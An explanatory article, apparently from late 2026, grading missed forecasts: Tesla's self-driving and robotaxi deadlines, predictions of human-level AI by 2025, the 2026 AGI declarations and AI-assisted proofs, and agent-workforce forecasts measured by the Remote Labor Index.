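In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves. Musk said on a call reported by Carsales that "our goal" was for a Tesla to drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York by the end of 2017 and then park itself, and that he felt "pretty good" about it. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported the trip as something Tesla expected, which is slightly stronger than a goal. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had promoted the software with a staged video, which it has since taken down, and had claimed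 that it only needed to validate technology it already had.

The drive didn't happen in 2017. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2017 4Q*, published after the deadline, still called it "upcoming". When an analyst asked about it on the February 2018 call (*TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*), Musk admitted, "I missed the mark on that front." He said Tesla had been preoccupied with producing the Model 3, its cheaper sedan, and could have done the drive only with "too much specialized code to effectively game it", which would have worked only on that route.

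The second reason is more revealing because a factory crisis might delay a nearly finished product by a few months, but a car that needs special code to follow one route isn't close to driving itself everywhere. Musk nevertheless set a new deadline of "three months, six months at the outside". Green Car Reports noted at the time that the software would be available to customers immediately, but Tesla missed that deadline too.

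### A million robotaxis

Musk made his most famous promise at an event for investors in April 2019. He said Tesla's cars would have every self-driving feature by the end of that year, they would no longer need the driver's attention by the middle of 2020, and regulators in some places would start to approve them by the end of 2020. "Next year for sure," he said in Dennin's account, "we will have over a million robo taxis on the road." They would operate "with no one in them", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019).

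The number sounds less absurd given that Musk was counting cars that customers already owned. He said Tesla had designed its hardware for robotaxis since October 2016, so new software could turn those cars into taxis. Owners would add their cars to a ride-hailing app and Tesla would take 25 to 30 percent of the revenue, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. The plan depended on the software, and at the end of 2020 Tesla had no robotaxis. The hardware may not have been ready either, since Fortune counts two full upgrades to the cars' computer between the promise and June 2025.

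### A deadline that stayed about a year away

The table lists these promises with later ones, from Tesla's earnings calls and Musk's other public remarks. Where he named only a year, the deadline is the end of that year.

| Made | Promise | Deadline | Lead time | Musk's wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | 90 percent of miles automated | Sep 2016 | 36 months | "should be able to" | Missed |
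| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy, safer than a person | Dec 2017 | 24 months | "I think" | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York | Dec 2017 | 14 months | "our goal" | Missed |
| Feb 2018 | The same drive | Aug 2018 | 6 months | "probably" | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Dec 2020 | 20 months | "for sure" | Missed |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | Dec 2021 | 11 months | "highly confident" | Missed |
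| Jul 2023 | Better than a human driver | Dec 2023 | 5 months | "I think" | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 months | "going to be" | Partly met |

The lead time on Musk's predictions fell from three years to about one between 2013 and 2016. After that it ranged from 5 to 20 months, averaging about ten. It varied partly because Musk often names the end of the current year, which is eleven months away in January and only five in July. The last lead time is short because by then he was promising a service in a single city.

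If a deadline is right, the remaining time shrinks by a month every month. Musk's promises of December 2015 and July 2023 are comparable because both were for a car that drives better than a person. In the seven years and seven months between them, his deadline slipped by six years, or more than nine months for each year that passed.

Tesla's software improved throughout. By June 2025 it was on its thirteenth version, and Tesla had replaced hand-written driving rules with a system trained entirely on data. Musk was right to see progress, but he kept underestimating how much more driverless cars needed.

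Musk missed deadlines both when he sounded certain and when he hedged. In February 2019 he said of a car with every self-driving feature by the end of the year, "That is not a question mark." When he made another prediction in July 2023, he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be again. The table shows only a small selection of his predictions. Hudson Labs (2026) lists 151 public predictions that he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, on self-driving and other subjects.

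#### Forecasts by other companies

Other companies were also optimistic in this period but tended to set longer deadlines. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it was funding with Volkswagen. Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted in September 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but human drivers still provided nearly all of them in 2021.

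Google did better. In 2015 it hoped to commercialize its self-driving technology by 2020, according to Korosec. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The service was small, but Google hadn't said how many cars it would run or promised that they would work everywhere.

### Why a good demonstration was not enough

A demonstration mostly shows how a car handles ordinary driving. Before a company can safely remove the driver, the car must also handle events so rare that a demonstration is unlikely to include one.

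Musk himself pointed this out at the TED conference in 2017. If a car crashes once in a thousand times, he said, you probably still won't be comfortable falling asleep in it. Suppose each of those thousand trips is 10 miles long, so the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which makes this car 50 times as dangerous as a person. (Counting unreported crashes brings the human figure closer to one every 200,000 miles, and then the car is 20 times as dangerous.)

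A passenger would find the danger very hard to notice. A journalist who took 20 rides would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no crash, since 0.999 to the power of 20 is 0.98. The drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles, or 280 of these trips, and 0.999 to the power of 280 is 0.76. So a car 50 times as dangerous as a human driver would have about a three in four chance of crossing the country without a crash.

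A fleet of 800 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day unsupervised, would crash about eight times a day. Human drivers driving the same distance each day would have one police-reported crash about every six days. A supervising driver prevents most of the car's mistakes from becoming crashes by braking or steering, so the car can seem nearly finished when it is still far from safe on its own.

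Further progress also gets harder as failures become rarer. If serious failures happen once every 10,000 miles, a test driver who covers 200 miles a day will see one every 50 days, but if they happen once every 500,000 miles, she will wait almost seven years. Failures turn up sooner in a large fleet, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the next, which may involve a different kind of road, weather or behavior.

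The company then has to show that the car is safe. To be 95 percent confident that the car crashes less than once every 500,000 miles, the company needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash, or three times the target distance. American roads have roughly one death every 100 million miles, so showing with the same confidence that the car's rate is lower takes about 300 million miles without a death. If engineers change the software substantially along the way, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

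In its July 2016 "Master Plan", Tesla estimated that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of driving, and said its cars were collecting just over 3 million a day, according to Dennin. At that pace Tesla would have reached the total around the start of 2022. Selling more cars would have brought the date forward, and some regulators might have accepted fewer miles, but the estimate gave little reason to think that driverless cars were nearly ready.

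Musk's deadlines are harder to explain because he understood the problem. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec in the same interview where he promised autonomy in two years. He was criticizing George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. Hotz had proposed a bet that his system could keep a car in its lane along one highway. Musk declined partly because he suspected that it could, though he doubted it would work on every road.

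By February 2018 he was expecting a sudden leap in self-driving, which he compared to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that went from losing to good Go players to decisively beating the world champion. The comparison fails because a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand isn't fit for the road, even though a Go program that loses one game in a thousand can still be the best player in the world.

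Musk has done better with promises of a single trip. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, and Tesla says one did, on a trip of about 15 miles.

### Where driverless cars stand in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States, mostly because of Waymo. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that the company had reached 14 cities by opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By October it was in 15 and said it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

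Most of those rides are in California. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to regulatory data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That weekly rate is around 70 percent of the national figure. Nearly half the miles its cars drive in the state carry no passenger, so there is clearer evidence that Waymo can operate without drivers than that its business is efficient.

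Tesla is much further behind. In January 2025, Musk announced unsupervised rides in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). Paid rides began on June 22 with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, so Tesla met the deadline but the rides were still supervised.

The first Austin rides without an employee in the car came in January 2026, about seven months late. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims, not officially confirmed, that monitors were following in other cars. In June Tesla extended the unsupervised service to the whole Austin area. It then had roughly 50 vehicles in the city, compared with more than 250 for Waymo, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi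 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026), although Musk had promised this for the end of 2025.

Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over one million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and to 3.3 million in October. By late November, Tesla was running cars without its staff on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though mostly in small parts of them. It still used a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

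Safety is harder to judge. In January the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles, several times as often as human drivers on either measure above. That estimate was based on a small fleet that mostly had monitors on board. The software has changed since, but 3.3 million miles is still far too few to compare death rates.

Musk's 2019 promise of robotaxis with no one in them has therefore come true on a small scale, about five years late. On October 21, Texas records showed 811 Teslas authorized for driverless operation, less than a tenth of one percent of the million he promised. His 2015 promise of complete autonomy is almost nine years overdue. Tesla's standard system for private cars still requires the driver to supervise, although the company has invited some customers to buy the Cybercab, its two-seater without a steering wheel or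 pedals. It is aiming for the first deliveries in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Some of Musk's deadlines are still open. In July 2025 he said customers would "confidently" be able to add their own cars to Tesla's taxi fleet in 2026, six years after his first target date. In October 2026 Tesla said this would happen in 2027, but according to a later Teslarati headline, Musk claimed it could happen "next month". In July 2025 he also said Tesla's ride-hailing service would probably reach half the American population by the end of that year. In January 2026 he changed this to between a quarter and half of the country, including dozens of major cities, by the end of 2026. The service operates in eight metropolitan areas with about a month left, so Tesla is almost certain to miss that deadline as well.

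## Human-level AI by 2025

Musk has set deadlines for AI as a whole as well as for cars, and several of them fell in 2025. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that "we're headed toward a situation where A.I. is vastly smarter than humans", and that he thought this was "less than five years" away. Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020) dates the interview to the last weekend of that month, so the deadline was late July 2025.

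Musk said that working with AI at Tesla made him confident about the direction, but he qualified the date with "I think". He added that not everything would go "to hell in five years" and that things would just "get unstable or weird", a prediction that no observation could confirm or refute. Fair Observer quotes him as saying that very smart people overlooked AI because they don't believe a computer could ever be as smart as they are. That may be true of some of them, but it's no reason to expect the change he predicted within five years.

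In April 2024 Musk made a more modest forecast, which Morris and BusinessLIVE reported, of AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025 and AGI within two years. This was a much weaker claim than his forecast four years earlier of AI vastly smarter than humans, yet he had still moved the deadline back by five months. In 2023 he had given a longer timeline of around five years, and in May 2024 he again said "next year".

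In April he also warned that demand for chips and electricity could limit progress, as Entrepreneur reported. The warning was sensible, but he didn't say how severe a shortage would have to be to change the date, so it can't excuse a missed deadline.

People often say that Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, also predicted AGI for 2025. In a November 2024 interview, Garry Tan of Y Combinator asked him what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered "AGI", and then talked about the child he was expecting. Some people took "AGI" as a forecast, and others as a joke or a remark about the work he was looking forward to.

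Altman's other statements from that winter don't settle whether he meant his answer as a forecast. In January 2025 he claimed on his blog that the company now knew "how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* That claim doesn't imply a date, because a company can know how to build something years before it finishes. At around the same time, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". A one-word answer to a question about what excites someone is too little to grade as a forecast. If Altman did mean it as one, it was wrong, as was Musk's.

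### Where AI stood at the deadline

At the end of 2025 AI was not smarter than any one human, whether that means in every field or overall.

If "human-level" means every field, one mental task that ordinary people can do and the best AI can't is enough to refute the prediction. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of a test created by the machine learning researcher François Chollet, contains many such tasks. His nonprofit, ARC Prize, released it in March 2026. Earlier versions were static puzzles with colored grids. In the new one, the player enters an unfamiliar environment, rather like a small video game, and has to explore it, work out the goal and keep learning over many steps. People solved every environment, while the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent.

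The tested models were at least as good as any available on December 31, 2025, so models from that date would probably not have scored higher. The score also applies to Musk's later deadline of April 2026, which came only weeks after the test's launch.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, so its tests make the gap look as wide as possible. A fairer measure of overall intelligence would cover many abilities, including the ones models are good at. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues published such a measure in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*. The most capable system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored 57 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean matching a well-educated adult, whereas Musk had predicted AI smarter than the smartest human.

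All of Musk's deadlines for 2025 passed unmet, and so did the one for April 2026. The best defense of his April 2024 forecast is that by 2025 chatbots could recall far more facts than any person. But that was arguably already true when he made the forecast, so he can't have meant that.

#### How large the miss was

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and helps it track what it has done. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison with March because the model gets no help designed by its own developer.

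The best score rose from 0.50 percent to 62.7 percent in a little over five months. Musk's prediction was still far off, because at his deadline, the end of 2025, the best models could do almost nothing on a test that people found easy. But eight months later, a model had closed more than half the gap. His 2015 promise of a fully autonomous car is almost nine years late, while his AI prediction may turn out to be only a few years late.

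That depends on how much we can conclude from one test. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes how Astra, without being told to, wrote its own software libraries during a game to solve problems it hadn't met before. This is impressive, but Astra loses what it has learned when the run ends, whereas a person who has finished one game is better at the next.

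High scores on a single test have misled people before. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition by convincing judges that it was a person, though it lacked most human mental skills. ARC-AGI-3 is much harder to pass by trickery, but it covers only part of what people can do.

### What would count as AGI

According to Kahn, Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, came up with the term independently a few years later, and it then caught on. Neither proposed a test for it. Others have since proposed several, and a system could pass one and fail another.

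#### Economic value

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies' contract reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a less demanding test, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion.

A profit target is easy to check, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI was far from the one that was supposed to prove it had built AGI. It reportedly had revenues of $13 billion that year, burned through $8 billion in cash and didn't expect to break even until 2030. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on competition. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI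 companies in the same position as Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google. Two labs could both build AGI and still miss such a target because competition kept their profits down.

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, or rates after inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates would rise about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Some AI executives talk about growth of 5 or 10 percent or more, which would put real rates near 10 percent. Rates have risen three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on data centers, but Astra's launch barely moved them.

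This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth. It is weaker evidence about Astra, because investors can misjudge a new technology, and a system could match people at most mental tasks for years before businesses reorganized around it.

#### A battery of abilities

Hendrycks and his colleagues split intelligence into ten areas, following a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and combined the results into one score. Google DeepMind published a rival framework, co-written by Legg, in March 2026. It also has ten areas, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, but requires a system to match the median person in all ten. The median comes from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

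The two rules can give very different results. Suppose a model matches people in nine areas and scores zero in the tenth. If all ten count equally, its average is 90 percent, which sounds close to AGI. But it fails DeepMind's rule no matter how much it improves in the other nine. This matters because AI has what DeepMind's researchers call a "jagged" profile. Models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but do much worse than average at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories.

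DeepMind's rule seems closer to what people mean by "general". An assistant who was brilliant at nine things but couldn't remember the previous day would need a colleague with her all day. An average is more useful for tracking progress, though, because it rises even while some weaknesses remain.

#### Learning new skills

Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not what it already knows. This is why ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no familiar task. His definition explains how the models of early 2026 could do so well in exams yet score almost nothing on his test. It also makes the change by September look larger than any other definition does.

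#### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes systems that need constant supervision, however excellent their work, and systems that excel only at programming. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, AI would probably need capable robots to qualify.

The Next Web gives the charter's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which omits the charter's references to autonomy and work. It is much easier to claim that a system meets that version. In September, Halperin tried GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, on a small piece of ordinary work, moving his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

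Forecasts of human-level AI by 2025 were wrong under all of these definitions. The differences between them matter more for claims people made in 2026, when AI met some definitions but not others.

### The declarations of 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed prematurely in March that AI had reached human level. Fridman had asked whether AI could build a billion-dollar company within five to 20 years, and Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He didn't name a company that AI had built, and he pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Later he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he was claiming that AI could briefly create a valuable business, which is far short of matching people at most intellectual tasks.

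In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that he thought the company had reached AGI, though he left readers to decide for themselves. TechSpot (2026) reported that he declared the start of the "AGI era". OpenAI's official account announced benchmark results without using the term "AGI".

Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining the term. On an earnings call shortly before, according to TechSpot, he had called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, which is a contradiction in terms because the G stands for general.

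Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. The same post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. That interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but it's a reason to want evidence, which he hadn't given. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize and knew more about Astra's most striking result than almost anyone, wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

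Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion, using a definition it had published in August 2025. Publishing the definition first prevented Forrester from fitting it to the result. But the first of its four stages of AGI, which Astra has supposedly reached, requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, and most people would call such a system a useful tool rather than AGI. Forrester also writes that this stage arrived "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although it had itself forecast the stage for between 2026 and 2030.

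Its criticism of Marcus, that he moves the goalposts, is stronger. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. But he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also drew up a ten-point list that includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Since Marcus wants Huang to name his definition, he should stick to one himself, and the Hendrycks definition is the fairer one for AGI.

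Musk went further than Huang. On November 22 he wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technology. El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant. He was replying to a post about a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had credited the proof to superintelligence the day before.

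Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that we still don't have "level-5" driving, meaning a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies like Musk's have billions of hours of data. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence," according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

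Other users objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry customers. Both objections are fair, and a learner driver starts with a good understanding of roads, objects and other people. But LeCun's main point still holds. If a system needs vastly more experience than a teenager to learn an ordinary skill, it isn't superior to people at everything, and by Chollet's definition it isn't very intelligent at driving. LeCun's examples can't rule out that AI is superhuman at mathematics.

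### The mathematical proofs

Two results from the autumn of 2026 are much better evidence than anything Huang offered. Both concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Before September, mathematicians had solved only one of them.

#### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. On September 8, OpenAI said an unreleased system had proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in its headline but noted that it was controversial.

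OpenAI had set the system to work on all six unsolved problems on September 1, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours. They produced a flow in which a vortex spirals inward, stretches and spins ever faster, even though the force driving the fluid is smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. Another model then took 17 hours to write out the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

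Part of the controversy is about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's software. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and said he got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their sessions helped improve its models. If the system had learned from their drafts, the proof would be weaker evidence of what AI can discover by itself.

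Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, nobody outside the company had verified it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. OpenAI's agents didn't prove it in September either. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had found with Claude.

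Nobody could read that much code, but checking the proof doesn't require it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks, which volunteers completed within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, so he hadn't accidentally proved something easier. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof.

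On November 25, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one with about 300,000 lines and another with about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had also claimed that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later apologized and said this was a joke.

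There is very little doubt left that the proof is correct, but it is hard to understand. Rubinstein's written account had reached 265 pages by November 22 and was still missing several steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires "rigorous human understanding" and expects reaching it to be arduous. It hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

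#### How much the proofs show

Anthropic had an interest in this result, just as Nvidia had one in Astra. Alpöge announced it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. But anyone with enough computing power can check the proof without relying on Anthropic. The result also surprised experts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that people and AI together might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

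Musk's conclusion still doesn't follow. Alpöge, who had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, combined the two ideas that started the proof and chose the setting for developing them. He says Claude then far outpaced him and used mathematics he hadn't mastered. This is strong evidence that AI can do mathematics that no person has managed, though here an expert pointed it in the right direction.

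Mathematics is also an unusually good field for AI, because a computer can check whether an argument works. A system can easily try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. A manager deciding whom to hire or a doctor choosing a treatment can't do that. The proofs would satisfy someone who defines superintelligence as surpassing the best people at one very hard intellectual task, but they would not meet DeepMind's definition, in which a single weak area is enough to fail.

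The two proofs do not support the forecasts for 2025 either. Internal systems produced both at least eight months after the deadline, and as late as August Claude had tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed.

### How the dates have moved

In August 2026 Musk forecast AGI for the end of 2027. Three months later he announced that superintelligence, which usually means something well beyond AGI, was already here. If he was right in November, his August forecast was more than a year too late. It's better to grade the August forecast at the end of 2027, because the November post included no test of its claim.

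Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his AGI estimate earlier, whereas most people who miss deadlines move theirs later. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By May he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

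The table shows these forecasts and some others. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the deadline is that many years after the date of the statement.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Jul 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Jul 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | Apr 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around Dec 2025 | Missed |
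| Musk | Apr 2024 | AGI "within two years" | Apr 2026 | Missed |
| Musk | May 2024 | "Next year" | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis | Dec 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Dec 2030 to Dec 2035 | Replaced by a nearer date |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | Human-level AI | End of 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
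| Turner | Oct 2026 | Superintelligence in 12 to 18 months | Oct 2027 to Apr 2028 | Open |

Hassabis's first and last ranges don't overlap, so he has changed his mind rather than refined an estimate. In ten months, the midpoint of his range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to around the end of 2028. He credits progress with AI agents for some of this. Forecasters should update when the evidence changes, and it changed a great deal in 2026. But he has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may not be purely his best guess.

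In April he listed what was still missing. Models don't update their underlying knowledge when they meet something new, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they make basic logical mistakes alongside brilliant work. DeepMind's framework identifies similar weaknesses. In 2028, checking whether these weaknesses remain would be more useful to a grader than checking whether someone has announced AGI.

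Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, made the boldest of the forecasts still open when he said at a conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Because he said "could", it would be hard to count the forecast as wrong if superintelligence doesn't arrive by then.

The next deadline comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

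This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI but easier to test, because it specifies how good the system must be, in how many fields, and how long it must work alone. The Riemann proof is good evidence that Claude meets the standard in mathematics. For Amodei's prediction to come true, the same must hold in most other fields by early 2027, without someone like Alpöge choosing the approach.

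## AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

Amodei's powerful AI would work alone for days or weeks. Sam Altman made a more modest forecast about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies".

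Altman wrote only "may", so a miss would be weak evidence against his judgment. He could have used a stronger word, as he did one sentence earlier when he called OpenAI "confident" that it knew how to build AGI.

The capability part of Altman's forecast is that some agents would become good enough to do work a company would otherwise give to an employee. Because he wrote "the first", a handful of such agents would fulfill this part. The deployment part is that companies would use agents so much that their output changed materially, but he didn't say how many companies or how large a change. A lenient grader could accept one call center that answers more customers, while a strict one could wait for a jump in national productivity.

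### Firmer versions of the claim

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, dropped the hedge. He said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents under the name Agentforce. At Davos in January 2025, he said today's chief executives were likely the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings", according to Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes him telling a panel there that executives would also manage digital workers "from this point forward". In *The digital labor revolution*, a Time essay published the same month, Benioff (2025) wrote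 that agents would "fundamentally redefine how humans work".

Benioff's line about chief executives is easier to satisfy than Altman's forecast, though it sounds bolder. A chief executive with 10,000 employees and one agent would satisfy it, even if the agent were useless. His most checkable statement was a target Salesforce announced in September 2024, a "vision" of one billion agents on Agentforce by the end of 2025. According to CRN's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings*, the company had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals by early 2025, more than 3,000 of them paid. Those deals would have had to average 200,000 agents each to reach one billion.

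Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He expected it to be very expensive to run at first, so his prediction could have come true even if Meta didn't use the system much.

### Agents on real freelance projects

The best direct evidence on whether agents could do paid work in 2025 comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Each project came with the brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost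 $200.

An agent received the same brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

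The best of the six agents, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. Manus tended to succeed on cheaper jobs, so its completed projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or only 1.2 percent.

Many of the failures were basic. About 46 percent of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupt or unusable files. Agents handed in eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses that looked different from one view to the next. They did better at making logos, separating vocals from a backing track, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

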